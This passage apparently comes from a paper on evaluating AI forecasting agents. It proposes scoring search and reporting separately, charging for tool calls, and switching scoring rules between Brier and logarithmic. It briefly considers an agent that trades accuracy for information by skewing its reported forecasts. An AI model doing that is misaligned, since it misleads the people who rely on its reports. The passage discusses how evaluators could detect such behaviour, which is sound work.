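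The evaluator should also score search and reporting separately, as Ye and colleagues did when they swapped articles between readers. If the agent trades accuracy for information, that should show up in its reporting, since independent readers of its evidence would give forecasts close to 0.45. A large gap between the agent's forecast and theirs isn't proof by itself, because capable readers also disagree. A gap that appears only when the report can bring the agent information would point to a trade.

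Evaluations should also account for the resources a model uses to search. AlphaBet's model could make up to 200 tool calls per forecast without any deduction from its reward. Even a small penalty can change which model looks best. In Turtel and colleagues' main comparison, the model trained on the Brier score had a loss 0.0005 lower than the one trained on the logarithmic score, but used 635 more tokens per answer. Adding 0.001 to the loss for every 1,000 tokens would put the second model slightly ahead, although a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

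An evaluator can test whether an agent searches sensibly by offering it evidence of known value and varying the number of points deducted from its score for looking. The website that lists Alice's pitcher was worth 0.0625 to her under the Brier score, so an agent in her place should consult it if the deduction is 0.03 but not if it is 0.10. Adding a useless source with a similar description, as Tang and colleagues did with their paired facts, would show whether the agent can tell which evidence matters.

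Changing the scoring rule can also help distinguish a model that chooses evidence to maximise whatever score it is promised from one that searches out of good habits. Alice's website was worth more than her other source under the Brier score and less under the logarithmic score. A score-maximising model should therefore switch sources when the evaluator changes the rule, while a model that searches out of habit would probably choose the same source both times. The difference is small in Alice's case, so a real test should use sources whose values differ more. Even if the model clearly switches, it may only be following the instructions in its prompt.
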